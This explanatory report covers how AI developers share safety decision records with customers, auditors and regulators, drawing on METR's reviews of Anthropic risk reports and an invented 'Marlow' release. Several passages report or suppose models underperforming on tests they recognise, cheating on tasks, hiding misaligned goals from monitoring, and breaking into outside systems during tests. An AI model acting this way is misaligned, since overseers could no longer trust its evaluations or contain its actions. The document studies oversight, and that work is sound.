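# Tiered disclosure of AI safety decision records to customers, auditors and regulators

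## What is a safety decision record, and why is it not published in full?

A safety decision record is the evidence, reasoning, objections and sign-off behind an AI developer's decision to release a model, restrict it, or use it internally. Developers publish part of this material, for example in risk reports (written arguments that the risk from their models is acceptable), and keep the rest private. Tiered disclosure means showing the unpublished part to some outsiders and not to others. A customer might read a summary, an auditor a fuller text under contract, and a regulator a confidential filing. Recipients who get the same part of the record on the same terms form a disclosure tier.

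### What happens at a release gate

A release gate is the point at which a developer must judge that a model's risk is acceptable before going further. At first, the gate worked almost mechanically. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework adopted in September 2023 by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

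Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and still listed version 3.4, in force since July 8, as current in early December (Anthropic, 2026). The policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Those recommendations call for a strong argument that a model is safe, with less weight on fixed levels. The written record therefore matters more than it used to, because outsiders can compare a model with a fixed level but have to read an argument to judge it.

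Under the policy, company experts assess the risks and draft a risk report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and make the resulting decisions about development and deployment. They send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

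Each report must cover the threats considered, the test results and other evidence about each model, the protections in place and how well they work, the risk that remains, and why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, bases its case on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A list of limitations follows, then a critique generated by a Claude model. The review Anthropic does before using a model internally takes up about a page.

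Internal use is also a decision point. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, that document covers Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic keeps for its own staff. Model 2's publicly available score on a test of how far a model can substitute for the company's researchers was 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, another Anthropic model.

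A risk report is only part of a decision record. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, not with each release. It does a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and the next risk report must cover certain internal deployments made since the last one. Drafts, raw test logs, internal comments and answers to reviewers' questions mostly stay inside the company. When METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* on the February 2026 risk report, it had seen five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions.

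At other companies, even the basic decision process can be hard to make out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's 34% was the highest. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, without making clear who had the final decision or a veto. The study measured written commitments, not conduct, so a low score does not prove that a company decided carelessly, but it does mean that an outsider often cannot tell from the framework who must approve a decision.

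### The reasons for withholding parts

Anthropic's policy lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redaction, which means removing passages from the version that others will read. The list is explicitly incomplete. Developers can make six overlapping kinds of argument for secrecy, and each justifies withholding less than it might seem to.

The clearest reason to withhold parts of a record is that they could help people misuse a model. This applies to working methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and to any account of a weapons pathway detailed enough to follow. It seldom applies to the overall risk rating, or to the fact that a safeguard failed and for how long. Anthropic has published facts of that kind. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, highlights the company's admission that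 it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

Security weaknesses call for a similar distinction between disclosing that a control exists and disclosing its details. Anthropic (2026) has said publicly that it plans to use decoys to catch intruders, including fake model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). Knowing that decoys exist is of little use to a thief who does not know where they are. The reason for withholding details also weakens with time, because a weakness is usually less dangerous to describe once engineers have fixed it.

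Trade secrets cover training methods, model size, cost and architecture. How far they justify withholding text depends on the test a company applies. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) withheld commercially sensitive text only where "any commensurate public benefit" did not justify revealing it, and its 2026 report on Mythos Preview used nearly the same wording. Anthropic's current policy lists protection of proprietary information without that qualification, and leaves an outside reviewer to comment on the balance between secrecy and public benefit. A bad test result is not a trade secret merely because it would embarrass the company or hurt sales.

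Another reason to withhold details is the worry that a published technique would bring every developer to dangerous capabilities sooner. That would harm the public even if the company lost nothing, so the concern is separate from trade secrecy, which protects the company's income. Mowshowitz offers it as one possible reason for keeping Model 2 internal. It is a stronger reason to withhold a training recipe than a figure for how much AI has sped up research, since the figure contains no method, though a rival might still use it to decide where to spend money.

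Legal exposure can mean a duty to keep something confidential, under export controls, national security rules or a contract, or the fear that a frank document will become evidence against its author. Anthropic's policy covers the duty but does not list the fear. Developers still have a real incentive to withhold such documents because, as Stelling and colleagues note, California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for a developer's violation of its own framework. A company's lawyers would want to hold back a memo recording a missed commitment, though that is the kind of record outsiders most need. Of the six reasons for withholding, this fear is the one that people outside the company have the least reason to accept.

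The last reason is to protect candour, since staff who expect their objections to reach a newspaper may soften them or stop writing them down. That is a fair argument for withholding names and perhaps exact wording, but a poor one for hiding that anyone objected, or on what grounds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Claude-generated critique in the August report disclosed that the decision to raise a risk level "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic published that sentence without identifying anyone. Its policy does not list candour as a ground for redaction. The policy protects people who object by providing anonymous reporting channels and banning retaliation against those who report breaches.

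Nothing on this list justifies withholding a whole record. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and argue that independent experts should therefore examine them and publish their conclusions. Who decides what can be withheld in a disputed case is a separate problem.

### Who needs the record, and for what

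Customers, meaning businesses that build a model into their own products, inherit some of its failures and possibly some liability. They need to know which safeguards protect their use, where those safeguards fall short, and what they must add themselves. Most have little need for the developer's full argument about catastrophic risk.

Outside reviewers usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, which lets them see material but not pass it on. They judge whether the argument holds, so they need the reasoning and enough of the underlying results to test it. Evaluators who work temporarily inside the company can go further, because they can question staff, search documents and run their own tests.

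Regulators need the record to see whether a developer has followed the law and kept its own commitments, and in some cases to decide whether to act. Legislators want it so they can question companies on the public's behalf and judge whether the law should change. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent the company a follow-up letter. The office asked what period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and what the models' prompts and reasoning contained.

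The public has the broadest interest in these records and usually the least access to them. People who never use a model may bear the consequences if it fails, and most journalists and independent researchers have only published material to work with. Investors and insurers have intermediate access, and can sometimes demand documents as a condition of investment or coverage.

### Five checks

Access to a document does not make it reliable. Anyone who receives part of a decision record can ask five things about it.

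1. Did the record exist at the stated date? A justification written after the release, or after an accident, is weaker evidence of what the decision-makers knew. Honest editing can blur the point as well. For its pilot report, Anthropic finished the main draft on August 20, 2025, and made further edits after reviewers had responded.

2. Is it the same for all recipients? A developer could give a regulator a cautious text and customers a cheerful one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a mild real case. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

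3. Is it complete? Every page may be accurate while the page that matters is missing. The Office of Rep. Casar was after this when it asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

4. Does it rest on true evidence? A reader of the report alone has to take its figures on trust. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, make clear that they worked solely from the company's internal report. They could test its logic far better than its data.

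5. Does the record support its conclusion? Good evidence can sit under a bad inference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Passing one check is weak evidence that a record would pass the others. A forged test result can have a genuine date and be identical in every copy, and a sound argument can depend on tests that nobody ran.

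### An invented record

Suppose a developer called Marlow decides on March 12 to release a model, Marlow 4. The company, the model and all the figures are fictional. The safety decision record for the release has six items.

| Item | Content | Main reason to withhold detail |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | Marlow 4 scores 58% on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments. The previous model scored 41%, and Marlow's alarm line is 65%. | Little, apart from the test questions |
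| Threat scenario | Eleven pages describe how a small team could use the model to get past the hardest steps in making a pathogen. | Misuse |
| Training changes | A new training stage improves long unsupervised work. The text gives the settings that made it succeed. | Trade secrets, speeding up competitors |
| Failed safeguard tests | Testers beat the misuse filter in 6 of 200 attempts, each by a different method. Engineers have blocked five of the methods. | Security, misuse, legal exposure |
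| Dissenting memo | A researcher argues that the model recognised the virus test and held back, and asks for a month's delay. | Candour, legal exposure |
| Dated sign-off | The chief executive and the head of safety approve release, provided that engineers block the sixth method within 14 days. | Almost none |

Marlow can publish the scores, but a score of 58% is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test. Marlow could publish those conditions too, and let a reviewer read the transcripts and the questions.

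Only a few people need to read the threat scenario, but they must be able to judge whether the pathway it describes is realistic. A government biosecurity specialist can do this, but a general auditor may not be able to. Customers need the resulting risk rating and the restrictions on use. Sending them the eleven pages of method as well would only add to the places from which the text could leak.

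Customers also should not see the training changes, since some of them may build competing models. But someone independent should review those changes, because the dissenting memo depends on them. If the new training stage rewarded the model for spotting tests, the researcher's suspicion becomes much more credible. An evaluator could read the settings on Marlow's premises without keeping a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which part of an audit team sees the most sensitive material on site under a strict NDA.

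What Marlow should disclose about the failed tests changes over time. On March 12, customers need to know that one weakness remains and how to protect their products until it is fixed. The method should go only to people who can help fix the weakness or verify the fix. Once engineers have blocked the method, Marlow has much less reason to keep the count of six failures from the public.

Without the dissenting memo, the record looks straightforward, with a score below the alarm threshold followed by an approval. In the memo, a researcher disputes the score, so a reviewer who never sees the memo will judge a stronger case than the one Marlow's leaders saw. The board, the reviewer and any regulator examining the release should have the full memo. The public could have the objection and Marlow's answer, without the researcher's name.

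The sign-off contains almost nothing dangerous, and Marlow could publish it the same day. On its own, it shows who took responsibility and on what condition, and gives customers a deadline, March 26, to hold the company to. If it also lists its attachments by title, anyone can see that a dissenting memo exists and ask to read it.

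## What do customers get to see?

Any business that buys access to an AI model can read what the developer publishes, including the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Beyond that, customers can usually get technical documentation, which EU law requires developers to give to some customers, and a security audit report, which they can read if they agree to keep it confidential.

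### Documentation under EU law

The EU's AI Act gives certain rights to "downstream providers", companies that build another company's general-purpose model into their own AI system. A firm that sells a legal research tool running on Claude is a downstream provider, but a law firm whose staff use the tool is not. The provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers may still protect their trade secrets.

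The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that customers must receive, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results are not on this list, although Article 53 includes them in the documentation that developers keep for authorities. A customer could argue that it needs some results to understand a model's limitations, but the EU AI Act does not specify which ones.

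Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code written by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency rules.

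*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) provides a Model Documentation Form that divides information among downstream providers, national authorities, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The form is therefore a small system of disclosure tiers, and anyone can look up which information each recipient gets.

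| Item on the form | Downstream providers | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, release date, architecture, intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Yes | No | No |
| Number of parameters | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | A range | Two significant figures |
| Evidence of authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint of the model file | No | Yes | Yes |
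| Computation used in training | No | Order of magnitude | Two significant figures |
| "Decision rationale" | No | Yes | Yes |

The last item describes how and why the developer made its main design choices in training, with a recommended length of 200 words. It does not cover the decision to release the model. The reasoning about whether the risk is acceptable belongs in the Model Report, a separate document for the AI Office that the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises.

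Customers have one advantage over the authorities, which is that developers should offer them their items without waiting for a request. The AI Office must ask, state its legal basis and purpose, and request only what is strictly necessary. In practice, customers may have to ask too. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a guidance page for customers, directs them to a web form to request model documentation.

Customers can also ask for information that is not on the form, if they need it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The developer must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Suppose a company is building a laboratory assistant on Marlow 4, the invented model whose testers found six ways past its misuse filter. On release day, March 12, the company asks whether any of those weaknesses remains open. Marlow could take until March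 26 to reply, which is also its deadline for blocking the sixth method, so the customer might not learn of the weakness until the day it is fixed. Marlow could also leave out details that it considers trade secrets.

Developers must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and protect them from unintended changes. That will help investigators more than customers, because the chapter entitles customers only to the latest version.

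Oliver and Bommasani state that anyone who receives information from the form must also respect its confidentiality and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The underlying rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, deals mainly with public bodies. For example, it requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it. It is less clear how far a private company may discuss the documentation with its own clients or consultants. A developer can remove this uncertainty by publishing the documentation, which the chapter encourages developers to consider.

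### Security reports

The established commercial document is the SOC 2 report, for which an outside accounting firm examines a company's controls. Controls are routine safeguards, such as regular checks on which employees can open sensitive files. The firm follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and its examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

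These reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, which Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* puts at 6 to 18 months. According to the Secure Controls Framework's *What is the difference between SOC 2 Type I and Type II?*, most large business customers require Type 2 because it covers more than a single day.

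Most SOC 2 reports are confidential, but METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is public and shows what they contain. It covers the platform on which METR runs its tests. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that the platform's security controls were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025, and would meet METR's commitments if they operated effectively. One of METR's procedures is a quarterly review of staff access. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether such a review would prevent unauthorized access. A Type 2 report would also require evidence that staff had carried it out each quarter.

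A favourable audit opinion has limits. METR's management wrote the system description and chose the categories the audit covered. The auditor did not examine the controls at Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, and warned that the description might omit things an individual reader considers important.

If Marlow's audit covered the system that stores its test results, a Type 2 report could give customers some assurance that nobody had tampered with the score of 58%. But neither type of report judges a release decision. The auditor would not assess whether the virus test was a good one, whether the model had held back, or whether Marlow's leaders should have accepted the remaining risk, so a developer with excellent controls could still release a dangerous model.

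The audit may not cover the systems a developer uses to make release decisions. OpenAI says its SOC 2 examination covers its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, and its business versions of ChatGPT. These systems handle customers' data, which is what most buyers want to know about.

Developers offer much the same set of documents:

- Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports for its commercial products, and customers can request copies through an online portal. It also holds a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. That standard comes closer to the subject of release decisions, but a certificate for a management system does not establish that any particular decision was right.
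- OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers a Type 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026, which starts where the previous report ended. It covers every SOC 2 category except processing integrity. Under its standard security terms, OpenAI also gives customers summary details of security tests and audits on request.
- Microsoft requires customers to sign in and accept an NDA before they can open some of its compliance documents. The barrier can be low, since Microsoft lets holders of a free Office 365 trial account download that product's SOC 2 report.

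Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3* explains that the company also publishes a shorter SOC 3 report for its Azure cloud service, based on the SOC 2 examination. One auditor's work therefore supports both a public report and a restricted one. AI developers could do the same with risk reports, though an auditor can test a control against a settled standard much more easily than it can test an argument about catastrophic risk.

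The confidentiality terms are strict. Salesforce, a business software company, offers OpenAI's report for 2025 on its *SOC 2 Report* page, under terms that bind readers as soon as they open the material. Readers may use it only to decide whether their company should use OpenAI's services, and may share it only with colleagues who need it for that purpose. They may not pass it to outsiders without OpenAI's consent unless the law requires it. Even then, they must warn OpenAI first where the law allows, and help if it wants to contest the disclosure. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models, has nearly identical terms.

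### Release reasoning and bargaining power

None of these documents explains why a developer judged a model safe enough to release. Anthropic shows its unredacted risk reports to its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, at least 200 employees and, in some cases, outside reviewers. Its policy does not mention customers, and there is no public sign that the company shows them more than the redacted version. So for release reasoning, Anthropic's customers are in the same disclosure tier as the public. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or Microsoft gives selected customers a fuller account, since a private briefing under an NDA could leave no public trace.

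Customers could demand more, but buyers bargain hardest over their own losses. Large buyers made SOC 2 reports routine by insisting on them, and a developer that wants a bank's business has good reason to answer the bank's questions. A security breach could expose a customer's data, but most victims of a pathogen made with a model's help would have no contract with the developer. A customer that pressed for the full risk argument would have to take on the negotiation, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

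The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), part of a state programme that certifies cloud services, describes Claude as a managed service with web, desktop and command-line access. This information is useful to a government agency choosing software, but it covers the service Anthropic sells, not the decision to release the model behind it.

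An insurer would have a stronger motive than most buyers to ask for the reasoning behind a release, because it might have to pay for a rare and very large loss. A bank also has a reason to look beyond the audit report, since the Journal of Accountancy notes that obtaining one "does not relieve the user entity of responsibility for risk". It is unclear whether any bank or insurer has demanded the reasoning. A small customer has little chance of negotiating access to it and will usually have to accept the standard terms.

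### What a customer can verify

Of the five checks, customers are best placed to make the one on dates. The EU form has spaces for a version number and the date of the last update, and an auditor dates and signs a SOC 2 report. A customer that saves a copy of a document it receives can later show that the text existed by the day it arrived. It can't do this for a sign-off or memo that stayed inside the AI company.

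Checking that all recipients have the same record is hard. Parts of the EU form are supposed to differ between recipients, and the confidentiality terms on SOC 2 reports prevent unrelated customers from comparing copies. The AI Office could ask for a developer's documentation and compare it with the version a customer received.

The blank form is public, which gives customers some help in judging whether what they see is complete. They can see that it includes an item on training choices that only authorities may read. They have no similar list for the rest of the decision record, so a customer of Marlow would not know that a researcher had written a dissenting memo.

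Customers can test the model in their own products, which can reveal that a safeguard fails in ordinary use or that the model performs worse than the developer claimed. They cannot reproduce tests that depend on secret questions or on a version of the model without safeguards. They are least able to check whether the evidence supports the decision to release, because they have only the published argument to assess.

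### When a customer finds a problem

A customer that finds a contradiction between a confidential audit report and something the developer has said in public can ask the developer for an explanation, and can stop using the model. Under terms like those on Salesforce's site, the customer cannot warn other customers, and there is no exception for volunteering the report to a regulator. The terms do not cover information the customer developed independently, so it can share the results of its own tests unless another contract forbids it.

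Since July 2026, downstream providers in the EU have also been able to report suspected breaches of the rules for model developers through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Those rules require the most advanced developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a customer can complain about safety work it has not been allowed to read. The customer must identify itself, show that it qualifies to complain, and give reasons, with supporting documents where possible. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, but a developer that later receives questions about an unusual fault may guess who reported it.

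A cautious customer could send its own test results with its complaint and name the confidential document without attaching it. The AI Office can then use its legal powers to request the document from the developer, so the customer does not have to break its agreement.

Businesses that only use a finished AI product have fewer options. They do not qualify for the downstream channel, and the European Commission tells people not to use its general AI Act complaints form to report breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. Some of their employees may be able to use the Commission's anonymous whistleblower tool, which is open to eligible people with a professional connection to a company that provides or deploys AI.

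## What can a reviewer check under a confidentiality agreement?

An outside reviewer who signs an NDA can read the developer's full argument that a model's risk is acceptable, which customers cannot see. The best public evidence of what a reviewer can do with that argument comes from METR, which published four such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and October 2026. METR agreed each time that catastrophic risk was low, though in the last review only as a best guess. It also found gaps in the reasoning, a miscounted survey and a wrong answer about how Anthropic had trained its models.

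In these reviews, the developer makes the case and the reviewer criticises it. METR did not aim to assess independently how dangerous the models were, so the results depend heavily on what Anthropic wrote down and what METR thought to ask.

### How the review works

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of the method. The report under review, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own does something that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use, and presented the exercise as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose.

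On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft, marked with the redactions it planned. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, but at first it could not discuss the material with most of its own colleagues. Soon afterwards, the METR team received a draft critique by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. Such a critique is valuable to outside reviewers because an internal team knows the company's systems far better than they do. Anthropic also shared samples of data from its tests for misaligned behaviour and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell short of a threshold for autonomous work.

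METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of factual assumptions on which it expected the argument to depend. For each one, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain why. The assumptions included these:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability.
- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose, even in earlier versions, and the company had monitoring that should have caught it.
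- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, would look misleadingly innocent.
- METR's access to the model was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally.
- Anthropic was not holding back anything else that researchers would consider essential for estimating how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

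A checklist makes it harder to mislead by omission. A developer can leave an awkward fact out of a long report without writing anything false, but once a reviewer asks about that fact directly, the developer has to disclose it, refuse to answer or lie. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was misleading could object.

The public can read the questions, but METR could not publish the answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. Readers can therefore see what the argument depends on, but they have to rely on METR's judgement that the answers were good enough.

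At least one of Anthropic's answers was wrong at first. The company told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, which would make its reasoning a poor guide to its goals. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the error to miscommunication inside the company. Written questions worked well here because Anthropic was willing to investigate its own answer.

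METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview people who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. One interview can catch a careless answer, but it is weak evidence of what other employees would have said.

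What a reviewer learns can depend on how they word a question. METR asked whether any whistleblowing had occurred over the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic gave a narrower answer, that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy relating to sabotage risks. The dissenting memo at Marlow, the invented company, alleged no breach of policy, so Marlow could truthfully give the same reply without mentioning the memo. A reviewer would do better to ask whether anyone had objected to the release in writing.

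### The October 2025 ratings

METR gave the main claims in the report up to three ratings each. Analytical rigour measured whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether Anthropic's confidence matched its evidence. Adequacy of information measured whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly or had left gaps that it could easily fill. Agreement recorded whether METR believed the claim, based on evidence from any source. The ratings for a single claim could differ.

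| Claim | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agree |
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
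| Little risk comes from targeted sabotage of safety research | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Agree |
| Little risk comes from poisoning later models' training data | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Agree |

METR rated a claim "non-critical" when it had found at least one significant issue but did not believe the issue greatly affected the main conclusion. METR gave no claim the worst rating, "critical".

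METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about concealment. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR answered that hiding a bad goal might not be a complex task, because training could have made concealment something like an instinct that leaves no trace in the chain of thought. The same objection weakened Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, since a model might recognise a test just as easily and behave well until it ended.

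METR's other significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, two ways a model might cause harm. METR thought current models could conceivably do such things at a company that took no precautions. It accepted the overall conclusion partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

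An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so METR dropped more than 11 of the original issues. The drop is good evidence that the review changed the report, because METR confirmed that the published text dealt with many of its earlier objections. But Anthropic settled others in conversation or in separate written replies. The public cannot see the earlier list, so it cannot tell which objections improved the report and which ones METR withdrew after a private explanation.

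### Two versions of each review

METR dealt with that problem in its next review, of a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It received the report on February 11, 2026, and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic replied with a revised report on March 3, and METR published reviews of both versions. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the February version, which assesses Anthropic's original argument. That version reveals more about how the company makes decisions, because the revised one includes the reviewer's help.

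METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March text, lists the issues that the revision had removed: two significant, six minor, and one that private correspondence had already settled. It also labels objections that METR dropped because of confidential information from Anthropic. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse work on AI safety research. METR objected that the improvement was weak evidence without an explanation of its cause. Anthropic then explained the cause privately and METR withdrew the objection, so readers know that an explanation exists but cannot judge it for themselves.

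Some private answers revealed flaws in Anthropic's evidence. The company had automatically scanned training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. A basic human check of those tasks largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and thought the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

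METR rated itself "uncertain" about one of the four key claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Part of its doubt came from its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, during which it found 19 attempts where Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models. Still, a reviewer with only Anthropic's documents would not have had those figures.

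### One missing survey answer

Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. According to the model's system card, three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted these five, and METR wrote in March that all of them had changed their answers. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

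METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, discusses the survey again. That section of the risk report covers the danger that AI could take over research and development, and it relied on the same 16 employees. This time Anthropic shared the survey questions and details of the follow-up. One of the five had never directly given the negative answer that Anthropic had counted. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR classed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but removed the issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

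One answer out of 16 would not change the conclusion by itself. But METR's many questions in the March review had not revealed the error, which was found only once METR had details of how Anthropic had reached the figure. Even then, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but could not rule it out from the exchanges.

The lowest probability an employee could choose in the survey was "less than 50%", so even if every employee chose it, there could still be a substantial chance that the model met the threshold. The survey also told employees that their answers would help decide whether the threshold applied, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

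METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's report did not show this. METR would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but it also relied on its own tests and on the public's months of using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A headline stating only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have omitted the more important finding about the quality of the company's argument.

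Months of uneventful public use can reassure a reviewer in May, but that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Someone reviewing the same report before release would have had to ask for more information. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have done so, and would have classed some issues as critical if the answers had been inadequate.

### The October 2026 review and the veto

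Jurkovic and colleagues had less to work with, and describe their review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August 2026 report as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

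The private version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a review limited to one document can therefore correct a false impression if the reviewer sees the unredacted version.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review, as it had in March and May, but did not use it. It redacted nothing in May or October, and METR reported that it had not changed its October conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. In March, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic scaled up and trained Opus 4.6. The October 2025 review also went through a publication check, under an informal understanding that Anthropic was checking for leaks of confidential information, not approving METR's conclusions.

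A veto can distort the evidence even if it is never used. A reviewer might soften its criticism to avoid a veto or keep its access, and counting redactions would not reveal that. If Anthropic had blocked a damaging review, the public record would contain only the favourable ones. METR had some protection against this for the March and May reviews, because Anthropic allowed it to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if nothing appeared. METR wanted to limit the company's control to redactions, and by October it expected its future work to have different terms. Its November review drew on much wider access to Anthropic's private data.

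### The five checks

**Did the record exist at the stated date?** METR can confirm that it had one version of the Opus 4.6 report on February 11 and another on March 3, as a customer with saved copies could. It cannot confirm which version Anthropic's leaders had when they released the model, because it received no dated copy at that time. To check the date of Marlow's March 12 sign-off, a reviewer would need to receive the file that day or find independent evidence that it existed then.

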